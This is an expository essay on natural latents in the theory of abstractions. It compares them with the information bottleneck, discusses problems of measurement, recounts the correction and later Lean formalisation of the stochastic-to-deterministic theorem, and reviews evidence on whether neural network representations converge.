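In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the idea of abstractions as redundant information was especially close to bottleneck methods. They singled out the deterministic bottleneck, the variant that penalises H(T), as "quite similar in motivation". The derivation below, which isn't taken from any of these authors, shows that the relation goes beyond motivation. It needs only the definitions above and Kolchinsky and Tracey's result about labels without noise.

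Use X₁ as the input of the bottleneck and X₂ as the variable to predict. The problem is then to choose a summary T, made from X₁ alone, that minimises

I(X₁;T) − β I(T;X₂)

Suppose that an exact natural latent Λ exists. Since Λ is a function of X₂, knowing X₂ is the same as knowing both X₂ and Λ, so

I(T;X₂) = I(T;Λ) + I(T;X₂|Λ)

The last term is zero. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and T is made from X₁, so T is independent of X₂ too. Therefore

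I(T;X₂) = I(T;Λ)

Whatever the summary, its information about X₂ is exactly its information about Λ. So predicting X₂ from X₁ is, for the purposes of the bottleneck, the same problem as predicting Λ from X₁. But Λ is a function of X₁, which makes this the case that Kolchinsky and Tracey studied, in which every input has one correct label. The bottleneck curve therefore rises along the diagonal and then goes flat:

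I(T;X₂) = min(I(X₁;T), H(Λ))

It has one corner, at Λ. In the ten-value example, the corner is at 1 bit, and the summary there is the label "lower" or "upper".

For every β above 1, the smallest possible value of the objective is (1 − β)H(Λ). A summary reaches it only if it determines Λ and contains no further information about X₁. So the solution is Λ, possibly relabeled or combined with noise unrelated to X₁ and X₂. The 2023 version of natural latents allowed the same changes, as with the die roll and the rain in Honolulu. The solutions are exactly the natural latents in the 2023 sense that one can make from X₁.

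The deterministic bottleneck removes the noise because H(T) includes the irrelevant bits too. For β above 1, the minimum of its objective is also (1 − β)H(Λ), but a summary T reaches it only if T and Λ determine each other. The deterministic bottleneck therefore gives the stricter kind of natural latent that Wentworth and Lorell adopted in 2025. Strouse and Schwab had changed the 1999 objective for much the same reason.

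The single corner helps Alice and Bob, although Kolchinsky and Tracey presented it as a problem for anyone who wants to vary the compression. If both compress X₁ to predict X₂, they end up with the same summary as long as both have β above 1, even if one cares much more about accuracy than the other.

Wentworth and Lorell make an informal version of this argument. They expect systems that predict some observations from others, with limited bandwidth at some point in between, to often represent natural latents. When an exact natural latent exists, this can be proved for any system that fully minimises the bottleneck objective at a β above 1. Whether a given system minimises that objective is an empirical question.

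Kolchinsky and Tracey's case is also a special case of a natural latent. If X₁ is a photograph and X₂ is its label, and each photograph has one correct label, then the label is an exact natural latent. The photograph determines the label, the label trivially determines itself, and once you know the label, you can learn nothing more about it from the photograph. The guarantee is correct but uninteresting here, because it implies only that any latent that fully accounts for the link between photographs and labels determines the label. Natural latents are informative when neither observation is itself the summary, as with the two chunks of gas.

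### The bottleneck without one

When there is no exact natural latent, the bottleneck still has solutions, and the same definitions show what they are. Because T is made from X₁ alone, its information about X₁ splits into the part that X₂ shares and the part that X₂ doesn't:

I(X₁;T) = I(T;X₂) + I(T;X₁|X₂)

The bookkeeping identity behind the data-processing inequality also gives

I(T;X₂) = I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|T)

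Substituting both into the objective turns it into

I(T;X₁|X₂) + (β − 1) I(X₁;X₂|T) − (β − 1) I(X₁;X₂)

The final term doesn't depend on T, so it has no effect on which summary is best. The other two are errors in the conditions for a natural latent. I(T;X₁|X₂) is the redundancy error in the 2023 sense, which measures what T contains about X₁ that X₂ could not have told you. I(X₁;X₂|T) is the mediation error. (The remaining redundancy error, I(T;X₂|X₁), is always zero for a summary made from X₁.)

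For β above 1, the information bottleneck selects the summary of X₁ that comes closest to being a natural latent, counting each bit of mediation error as β − 1 bits of redundancy error. At β = 2 the two errors count equally. If an exact natural latent exists, both errors can be zero at once, so every β above 1 gives the same answer.

For the noisy bit, the two errors can't both be zero, and the solution depends on the trade-off parameter. The table gives the errors for the summaries in the earlier example, where T is X₁ flipped with some probability.

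| Chance that T differs from X₁ | Redundancy error, bits | Mediation error, bits | β at which this T is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.469 | 0 | only as β → ∞ |
| 0.05 | 0.298 | 0.115 | 2.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 1.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.358 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.531 | any β up to 1.56 |

Keeping X₁ gives perfect mediation but leaves a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, the uncertainty about X₁ that remains after seeing X₂. Keeping nothing gives perfect redundancy but leaves all 0.531 bits of shared information unexplained. A continuous range of noisy copies lies in between, each optimal for some β, but none comes close to satisfying both conditions. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes the same tradeoff in another distribution, where tossing a coin to set the latent in ambiguous cases replaces the redundancy error with a mediation error.

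The bottleneck always returns a representation, which depends on the chosen β, but the conditions for a natural latent can fail, as they do for the noisy bit. This makes natural latents the more demanding theory. I think this is an advantage, because a method that always gives an answer can't show that two observations have no shared concept behind them.

The bottleneck and natural latents still differ in two ways. A bottleneck summary is computed from X₁ alone, while a natural latent may depend on both observations, so in the approximate case there may be better latents than any bottleneck summary. The bottleneck also treats the two observations differently. With a very large β, it summarises X₁ by its minimal sufficient statistic for X₂, or, with the roles reversed, X₂ by its minimal sufficient statistic for X₁. Both statistics always exist for variables with finitely many values, but an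 exact natural latent exists only when they are the same variable.

For the noisy bit, they are X₁ and X₂, which disagree one time in ten. So by the translatability theorem, Alice has no latent for these two bits that is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's. If hers is X₁, his may be X₂, and knowing X₂ would leave her with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X₁.

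## Measuring natural latents: choice of variables, precision and approximation

In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 experiments, whether a layer seemed to compress depended on its activation function and on the bins they used to measure it. Wentworth and Lorell define natural latents on a probability distribution, so activation functions and bins play no direct part. But measuring a natural latent still requires choosing which two observations to compare, how precisely to state the latent, and how to measure and limit the errors, and each choice can change the result.

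### Which two observations to compare

A natural latent is always defined relative to particular observations. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that a harmless-looking change of observations can remove all the redundant information. Their example is a pair of particles that are always on the same side of zero. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the side is redundant. But if the pair is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, as physicists often do, nothing is redundant.

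Suppose a fair coin puts two particles either both near +10 or both near −10, and each particle then strays from that point by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the observations are the two positions, the side the coin chose is very nearly an exact natural latent, and it contains 1 bit. You can tell the side from either position unless a particle strays by 10 standard deviations, and once you know the side, one position gives no information about the other.

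If the observations are instead the centre of mass and the difference between the positions, you can still infer the side from the centre of mass, but the difference depends only on how far the particles strayed. The sum and the difference of two independent normal variables with equal variance are independent, so the two observations share 0 bits, and the only natural latent between them is a constant.

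Both descriptions contain the same information about the particles. A one-to-one relabelling of each observation separately preserves natural latents because it preserves mutual information. But changing to centre-of-mass coordinates mixes the two observations, which can create or destroy a natural latent.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also mention simpler changes, such as copying variables or combining several into one. If you include the position of one gas molecule in both chunks of gas, that position becomes redundant. If you combine the two chunks into one, there is no second observation for it to share information with.

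The distance between the observations also matters. You can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, and this speed is relevant to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has wiped out any information about it. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this objection to Wentworth's earlier theorems, which described the limit of infinite distance. The later theorems about natural latents avoid it because they apply at any distance and allow for errors, but someone still has to choose the distance.

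A good reply is that the choice of variables is part of the question. The translatability theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, and it holds whether those variables are positions or centres of mass. The bottleneck also needs a choice of Y. The bins of 2017 were different, because they were supposed to be a neutral way of measuring one fixed quantity. A weaker reply is that most practical settings have a single sensible choice of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner call this extremely speculative and point out that there is no good theory for finding the right variables.

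This reply makes the theorem less useful, though. The theorem was meant to show when two minds must share a concept, but it assumes that they already describe the world with the same variables. Suppose Alice thinks in positions and Bob thinks in centres of mass and differences. Bob's two observations are independent, so he needs no latent to explain a correlation between them. He could easily work out the side from the centre of mass, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that he has a concept of "side".

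### How finely to state a latent

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the example of a biased die rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and describes the bias as a natural latent "to reasonable precision". The qualification is necessary because the bias is a continuous number. 1,000 rolls aren't enough to determine all its decimal places, so its redundancy error is infinite unless it is rounded.

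A coin is simpler. If its bias is near 0.5, then 1,000 flips determine the bias with a standard deviation of 0.0158. For someone who has seen those flips, the uncertainty about the rounded bias is roughly

log₂(4.13 × 0.0158 / rounding step)

where 4.13 is √(2πe), from the entropy of a normal distribution. This gives about 2.7 bits when the step is 0.01 and 6 bits when it is 0.001. Coarser rounding makes the redundancy error smaller but the mediation error larger, because the two batches of flips remain related through the part of the bias that the rounding removed. The table gives both errors for a coin with a bias near 0.5. (The formula breaks down for the two coarsest steps, so those rows come from a fuller calculation.)

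| Rounding step | Redundancy error for each batch, bits | Mediation error, bits | Sum of the three errors, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | under 0.001 | 5.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.0 | under 0.001 | 12.1 |

The theorem's guarantee depends on the rounding step. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, his uncertainty about Alice's rounded bias is at most the sum of the two redundancy errors. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a step of 0.001 gives an average redundancy error of about 5.6 bits. The bound is then about 11 bits, which is uninformative because someone who has never seen the coin has only 10 bits of uncertainty about a number with 1,000 possible values. With a step of 0.1, the bound is 0.65 bits, compared with a maximum uncertainty of 3.4 bits.

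The theorems answer the worry about precision by including the error at every precision. If one researcher rounds to 0.1 and another to 0.01, they get different errors because they are studying different latents, and they can agree on all the numbers. In the dispute over tanh and ReLU, changing the bins could turn a falling mutual information curve into a flat one, and there was no finite true value to check either curve against.

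These numbers don't determine how small the errors must be before a latent counts as approximately natural. Among evenly spaced steps, the smallest sum of errors for the coin is about 1.5 bits, and more flips don't reduce it. With 4,000 flips in each batch, the standard deviation and the best step both halve, but the sum stays at 1.5 bits. The information that the batches share grows from 3.9 bits to about 4.9, so the errors shrink only relative to the shared information.

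We can calculate these errors for a coin because we know its distribution. For photographs or text, we would have to estimate them from samples, and the problems with the bottleneck's information planes began with estimation.

### When Alice and Bob almost agree

Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but their translatability theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations, which real agents never do. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell tried to relax this assumption and found a counterexample.

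A communication channel has an input X₁ and an output X₂, each a million random bits long. The channel either works perfectly, so that X₂ = X₁, or is broken, so that X₂ is independent of X₁. Alice gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because each of them gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the case the other thinks almost certain.

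For Alice, X₁ is very nearly a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X₂ determines it unless the channel is broken, so the redundancy error is about 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is very nearly a natural latent, because under his probabilities the two observations share only about a billionth of a bit. So Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, although both satisfy the conditions almost perfectly.

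The example becomes more extreme as the numbers grow. If the messages have N bits and the small probability is 2⁻ᴹ, the KL divergence between the agents' distributions is about M bits, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, and the latents differ by N bits. Small errors and a small KL divergence therefore don't guarantee that the latents are similar.

Whether Alice and Bob almost agree is debatable. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but they would give odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 on opposite sides of a bet about whether the channel works. Wentworth and Lorell considered a distance measure that would treat Alice's and Bob's distributions as far apart. They were reluctant to give up KL divergence, partly because it fits naturally in thermodynamics, to which they hoped to connect the theory.

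Another possibility was to require a latent built by drawing fresh values of each observation given the other. For Bob, this latent is almost always noise, and for Alice it almost always contains the message. The two latents still differ by about a million bits. But if Alice and Bob both learned the value of such a latent, their forecasts of the observations would differ by only about 100 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell did not know whether this holds beyond the example. They also suggested assuming one true distribution, with each agent looking for latents that are natural under it.

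A simpler reply is that the disagreement would end once Bob saw the channel in use. A single message arriving intact is 2^1,000,000 times more likely with a working channel than with a broken one, which overwhelms his prior odds of 2⁻⁵⁰. Perhaps a sensible agent with two incompatible hypotheses would also keep a separate latent for each, instead of looking for one latent that suits the mixture. A little evidence could then rightly change which concepts the agent uses, as one decisive experiment can change how scientists describe a system.

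That seems a good answer for agents who have seen plenty of evidence about the same channel. But it is not the theorem Wentworth and Lorell wanted, and it is not obvious how to recognise such mixtures in a distribution nobody has written down.

### Information that nobody can extract

Like mutual information, the conditions for a natural latent don't account for how hard information is to extract. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a one-way permutation, a function that shuffles the possible values of a variable and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The mutual information between a value and its shuffled version is as high as it can be, even though the original can't feasibly be recovered.

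The claim that natural latents are unique does not account for how hard it can be to translate between them. Suppose both observations include the same random 256-bit string s, along with unrelated details. Then s is an exact natural latent, and so is π(s), where π is a permutation that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, because each string determines the other. If Alice uses s and Bob uses π(s), the theory treats them as having the same latent. Alice can quickly translate her latent into Bob's, but a researcher who finds π(s) among the activations of Bob's network could not, in practice, recover s.

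Amjad and Geiger similarly criticized the bottleneck for scoring a representation the same whether or not a simple rule can decode it. This flaw matters more for natural latents, because a researcher looking for human concepts inside a network has little use for a representation that nobody can decode.

The reply here is mostly a hope. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that the information-theoretic results might largely carry over to a theory that includes computation, and they pointed to existing work on information theory with computational limits, but they also thought it very plausible that this would require significant extra work and important changes. An encrypted latent would be awkward for Bob too, because the rest of his network would have to compute with it. The theorems don't cover this argument, though, because they are only about distributions and not about how minds work.

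### Latents with and without randomness

Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents "stochastic" under the 2023 definition, which allows them to be partly random, and "deterministic" under the stricter 2025 definition.

In the stochastic sense, the coin's exact bias has a redundancy error of only 0.5 bits for each batch, however many decimal places you include. This is because seeing the second batch after the first halves the variance of your estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2 bits of information. The bias mediates exactly, so its errors add up to 1 bit. In the deterministic sense, you have to round the bias first, and the best evenly spaced rounding gives a total error of about 1.5 bits.

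Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data than deterministic ones. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, you can search for three variables where each mediates between the other two. Deterministic latents have the cleaner guarantee, however. If every approximate stochastic latent implied that a nearly equally good deterministic one exists, researchers could look for stochastic latents and rely on the deterministic ones.

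When there are no errors, it is easy to prove that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one. The values of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks, like the lower and upper halves in the ten-value example, and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case. They wanted to show that if a stochastic latent with error ε exists, so does a deterministic one with an error of 2ε or 3ε, or at least not much more.

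Nobody claimed the bounty, and in August 2025 they published a proof of their own. It had three steps:

1. Replace the latent Λ with a new latent Λ′, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₁ alone. Once you know X₁, X₂ then tells you nothing more about Λ′, so one redundancy condition holds exactly.
2. Consider all the latents that are at least as good as Λ′ on every condition, and choose one whose errors can't be improved without making another error worse.
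3. Merge the values of this latent that lead to the same forecast of X₁. The merged latent is a function of X₁, and merging doesn't increase any of the errors.

One example from the discussion of the proof is a bathroom's temperature, which affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose bumps. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about the mirror from your skin. After seeing the mirror, you also learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, though you still don't know it exactly. The proof would replace the temperature with something like "is this a temperature at which the mirror fogs up?" You can read the answer off the mirror, and also off your skin if goose bumps start at about the same temperature as the fog.

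### A flaw in the first step

The first step needed a separate theorem, from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), that the redrawn latent's other redundancy error is at most 9 times as large as the original errors. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who were working through the proof to try to improve that factor, showed that the theorem was false.

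The mistake was in an approximation. Wentworth and Lorell first scaled all the errors down by replacing the latent with a blank value most of the time. They then approximated KL divergence as a squared distance, which works when two distributions are very similar. This requires the ratio of the two probabilities of each outcome to be close to 1, and scaling doesn't change that ratio. For example, scaling might turn probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 into 0.0002 and 0.0006, which are very close together but still differ by a factor of 3.

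Gillen and Harwood found the flaw through a computer search, which turned up a distribution where the error grew more than tenfold. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before he began to doubt the proof. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and attributed them to numerical error. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood then found distributions for which the ratio of errors grows without limit, so no larger constant could make the theorem true. While checking the problem, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% sure it was "a fundamental and fatal flaw" for much of their theory.

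On 31 October 2025, Lorell proved that the first step does work if one measures errors differently. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions, U and V, with their average, M:

JS(U,V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M)

With this measure, each error of the redrawn latent is at most 5 times the sum of the original errors. The two measures differ partly because KL divergence can be enormous when one distribution gives a very low probability to an outcome that is likely under the other, while Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit.

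This is the closest parallel to the dispute over bins, because the same claim is false under one measure and true under another. Lorell wrote that he wanted a more solid justification for whichever measure they ended up using. KL divergence already has one advantage that the 2017 bins lacked. Under KL, the errors are conditional entropies and mutual informations, which add up in the bound on how well Bob's latent determines Alice's. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, the natural latents theorems would need new proofs, and their guarantees would be harder to interpret.

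### Evidence before a proof

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original conjecture, which uses KL divergence. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Gillen and Harwood, 2026), posted in January, reports an almost complete proof for two variables that each take two equally likely values. The proof would show that the smallest possible sum of deterministic errors is at most about 1.82 times the smallest sum of stochastic errors. Tens of hours of automated searching found no higher ratio for other pairs of two-valued variables, or for variables with three values.

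The noisy bit is one of the cases they studied. Three simple deterministic latents are always available: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. For the noisy bit, the best of these is a copy, with a total error of 0.469 bits. A stochastic latent Λ can do much better if it equals the two bits with probability 0.96 when they agree and is a fair coin toss when they disagree. Its mediation error is 0.059 bits and its two redundancy errors are 0.105 bits each, for a total of 0.269 bits. The best deterministic latent's total error is about 1.75 times as large.

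Gillen and Harwood hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that no stochastic latent could be much better than the best of the three simple ones. This approach can't work for larger variables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of 2,000 random bits that share their first 1,000 bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, but the constant and both copies have errors of 1,000 bits. Gillen and Harwood thought an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

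### The proof of August 2026

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof that he had produced by spending about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The theorem covers any two variables with finitely many values. It says that some deterministic function Γ of the observations satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ]

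for every latent Λ. The left side is the sum of the deterministic errors of Γ, and the right side is C times the sum of the stochastic errors of Λ. The constant C is 1,771 and is the same for every distribution.

Lorell didn't write the proof out in ordinary mathematics and said he had not checked its internals carefully. Lean rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but the formal statement could still differ from the intended one, and language models sometimes add an assumption that makes a theorem easier to prove. Before Lorell's proof appeared, another researcher had written his own formal version of the conjecture without AI. He connected the proof to his version with a little extra code and ran the result through a stricter checker, which accepted it. This is good evidence that the theorem is the intended one, and much better evidence than the August 2025 proof had.

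Others soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and a separate proof showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2. Another contributor, relying mainly on GPT-5.6, produced a Lean proof for any number of observations, with a constant that depends on that number.

The size of the constant C matters in practice. The exact bias of the coin has stochastic errors that add up to 1 bit, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 96 bits. The two batches share only 3.9 bits, so even a latent that never varies would have an error of only 3.9 bits. To guarantee errors below 1 bit, the stochastic errors would have to add up to about 0.01 bits or less. With C = 2, the guarantee for the coin would be 2 bits, not far from the 1.5 bits that simple rounding achieves.

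The theorem also limits only the sum of the errors. If a deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, even the smallest redundancy error it can have may be arbitrarily many times larger. The noisy bit shows this. Let Λ reveal X₁ one time in 100 and be blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors total 0.005 bits. The constant doesn't mediate as well, because its mediation error is 0.531 bits. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times as much as Λ. The ratio grows if Λ reveals X₁ more rarely.

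If a stochastic latent has small errors, a deterministic latent exists with errors at most 96 times as large. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the deterministic latent, and Lorell has said he would like a proof that does.

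## From theorems about distributions to claims about trained networks

The theorems about natural latents concern probability distributions, not training, but they have one consequence for networks. Suppose a network predicts X₂ from X₁, everything it uses passes through one layer T, and an exact natural latent Λ exists. Then the layer has as much information about X₂ as about Λ, so H(Λ|T) is exactly the amount of information shared by X₁ and X₂ that the layer has lost. A layer that loses none of it determines Λ, whatever the architecture or training method.

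This is weaker than it sounds, because with a finite dataset, every layer of almost any tanh network determines the whole input, including Λ, before training starts. So the claim that a trained network has learned a concept must mean something more, perhaps that a layer keeps Λ and little else, or that a simple rule can compute Λ from the activations.

Where an exact natural latent exists, the "little else" version of the conjecture is the 2017 compression claim with Λ in place of the label. A layer that contains Λ and nothing more lies at the corner of the bottleneck curve, so a network that starts with more information and ends there has compressed.

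### Why a learner might find natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell say that convergence between minds wasn't the main focus of their 2025 paper, but they give two intuitions for it in the discussion. The bandwidth intuition is that a system predicting one observation from another through a narrow channel should tend to pass the natural latent along, because that latent is the smallest mediator. The robustness intuition is that a system that must cope with losing any single input should tend to track the natural latent, because it holds all the redundant information. For example, a thermostat with several sensors, any of which may fail, does best to rely on what they all measure.

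Both arguments are plausible, but they describe what a good design would do. Training might not find that design, and a large network may not be short of bandwidth. Lorenzen and colleagues saw late compression in ReLU layers only when they made the layers very narrow.

A reply to John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, argues that gradient descent struggles to find solutions whose parts are useless until they all fit together, because it makes small local changes. Its example is subset parity, the task of determining whether a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of ones. The number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the size of the solution.

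A network would probably never learn the natural latent in the following example. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 100 bits, random except that a secret set of 30 positions in X₁ contains an odd number of ones exactly when a secret set of 30 positions in X₂ does. Whether that number is odd or even is an exact natural latent, because each string determines it and the strings are independent given its value. It is the one bit the strings share, but a network that uses only 29 of the 30 positions predicts no better than chance, so training has no gradual improvement to follow. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that systems will "often" represent natural latents, which allows for such cases, but nobody has said how often.

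It is also unclear which latents a network would learn. Robert Adragna points out that a collection of dogs has a natural latent for "dog" and possibly another for every subset, such as the grey dogs with three legs. Twenty dogs have more than a million subsets. A learner can't represent all these possible latents, and the conditions for a natural latent don't rank them.

A theory that made predictions about learners would have to include the details of training. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) illustrates this, although it uses a different definition of abstraction. Its theorems concern how a network's layers come to represent features such as shape and colour during training. Its experiments included small image networks trained on pictures of coloured objects, with 20 random starts for each setting. Abstraction in the last layer was lower when the initial weights were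 larger and higher when the network was deeper, but neither factor is part of the definition of a natural latent.

### The missing experiments

The 2023 critique *Natural Abstractions* had already pointed out that the theory had no selection theorems, which would show that a system under a given kind of training or evolutionary pressure will develop a given property. The theory also had no result showing that abstractions are small or that they come in a discrete set, as words do. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore advised against treating the existing theorems as significant evidence for the main claims.

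Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that nobody had run major experiments. Wentworth regarded the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and in April, September and December 2021 he had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on the question, with mixed results. Separately trained image networks often develop similar features, but other studies found features that appeared in only one network. In a study of networks trained on group theory problems, the networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they shared an architecture and saw the data in the same order.

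Wentworth agreed with much of this. He accepted that the theory lacked support for several key claims and said he had been overexcited when he called one of them basically proven. He replied that he ran experiments when they told him something about the right answer, and that he had done some simple checks on small networks trained on handwritten digits. He believed he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. But for the details that were still unsettled, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

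The bottleneck's history supports that worry. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured a real effect in 2017, but it was closer to clustering than to lost information. The worry is also a reason to treat the empirical claim as tentative until someone solves the measurement problem.

Wentworth and Lorell did try to apply the theory. In late 2023 and early 2024 they spent three to four months on an image editor meant to let users change a picture by adjusting natural latents inside an existing image-generating network. They hoped the changes would match human concepts, such as moving one person's head. They tried the quickest and crudest method at each step, and the editor did not work very well. Wentworth later called the project a mistake, mainly because it gave them so little useful feedback. The poor results could have come from the theory or from the shortcuts, and they could not tell which.

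*The Plan − 2025 Update* describes a more direct approach, which is to train networks with several architectures on data from the physical world, work out how each represents it, and look for what they have in common. Wentworth calls this side of the research "wide open", and his examples of relevant tools don't address the central question of how structure in the world ends up in a network's weights. As of October 2026, no published test appears to measure mediation and redundancy errors in a trained network's activations.

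*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* gives some reasons why such tests are hard. The conditions are strict, so natural latents are difficult to find. Concepts overlap (an orange is both a fruit and roughly a ball), and networks may store them in combination. Language models also learn mostly from text, so a natural latent of the physical world may not be a natural latent for them.

### Do networks converge?

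Instead of a direct test, Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different networks end up with similar representations. The best-known source, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024), proposes that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data, and reports that the match between models rises with capability. *An Ontology of Representations*, a forum post from February 2026, describes this hypothesis and Wentworth's as expressions of the same "pervasive optimism" that reality has natural divisions which any capable mind will find.

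A common way to measure the match is to run pictures through a vision model and their captions through a language model. For each picture, researchers list the ten other pictures with the closest activations, then do the same for its caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the similarities between all pairs of items, so they capture the global layout as well as the local neighbourhoods.

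Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network deeper or wider can in itself raise these similarity scores. Since more capable models are usually larger, a rising score could reflect size alone. Their correction compares each score with the scores from randomly permuted data, where any match is accidental. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction the upward trend largely disappeared in the global measures, which depend on how far apart items are, but remained in neighbourhood overlap, which depends only on which items are neighbours.

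Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, challenged half of that result. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the highest score. The paper showed that correcting this maximum can remove the trend in the global measure, so Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question. As in the dispute over bins, whether the effect appears depends on a processing choice, but here both sides agree that neighbourhoods match.

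Researchers also disagree about whether vision and language models match more closely as they improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the match stops improving for recent language models, and that richer captions raise it only up to a point. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the match keeps improving for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both papers report that vision and language models match each other less well than two models of the same kind do.

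The gap may be permanent. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) presents evidence that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and attributes this to the data, since no adapter can recover what a caption omits. The paper rejects the strong version of the hypothesis but accepts partial alignment.

So the evidence supports partial convergence. Different networks represent the same things as similar, most clearly when they process the same kind of data. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find shared concepts, but it doesn't establish that the networks share natural latents.

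### Why convergence is not enough

Two networks that copied their inputs would match perfectly without having selected anything. Networks may also match because they share an architecture or learned from the same websites. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, apparent alignment may be spurious correlation.

Natural latents offer such a criterion, but the similarity scores don't test it. If a model trained on photographs and one trained on captions both group dogs together, then "dog" can be worked out from either the photograph or the caption, which is evidence of redundancy. Mediation also requires that, once you know the picture shows a dog, the photograph gives you no more information about the caption. If the caption mentions the breed or the beach behind the dog, then "dog" is redundant but doesn't mediate, like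 the answer to "is the temperature above 50°C?".

A score can also change when the shared latent doesn't. Suppose two networks both sort 1,000 items into ten equal classes and order the items within each class independently at random, so that they share only the class. An item's ten nearest neighbours in each network are then drawn from its 99 classmates, and the two lists overlap by about 10% on average. With 100,000 items and the same ten classes, each item has 9,999 classmates and the overlap falls to about 0.1%.

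*Back into Plato's Cave* reports something similar in real models. The overlap between vision and language models drops as the dataset grows. They agree on coarse categories almost as much as models of the same kind do, but their agreement on the fine ordering within a class falls well short of that level. This is compatible with a shared latent at the level of classes, but also with two networks that share part of a larger structure.

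Two networks can also share a natural latent and still have a low similarity score, because scrambling a latent with a reversible code leaves it a natural latent but can destroy the geometric match. A high similarity score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to share a natural latent.

### What the precedent might mean

The order of events in the bottleneck's history is a warning for natural latents. The 1999 mathematics was sound, but it started from a known distribution. Tishby then applied its central quantity to the training of neural networks, where the distribution was unknown and the quantity was infinite or constant. By the time others had worked this out, the theory already had a following and an explanation for why networks generalise. The theorems about natural latents are also sound, but most of their practical value depends on the hope that trained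 networks represent natural latents in a form people can find. If networks don't, the theorems won't help anyone locate human concepts inside an AI system.

The argument against applying the precedent is that the theorems make no claims about training, so they contain nothing like the 2017 claims to refute. Saxe and colleagues disproved general statements about stochastic gradient descent, while Alice's guarantee holds whether Bob learned by gradient descent, evolution or reading a textbook. Much of Wentworth's work is also about the world rather than minds, and physicists can check those claims without looking inside a network. For instance, the chaos that erases the details of a gas would limit a superintelligence's predictions as much as a human's.

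This defence is right about the theorems, but it gives up the conjecture. Even the theorems need conditions that two trained networks won't meet exactly. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes the main remaining loophole as sensitivity to small differences in the agents' predictions, as in the broken channel example. A comment under the Wentworth and Lorell paper mentions partial workarounds, including a version of the theory based on idealised learners that consider every computable hypothesis.

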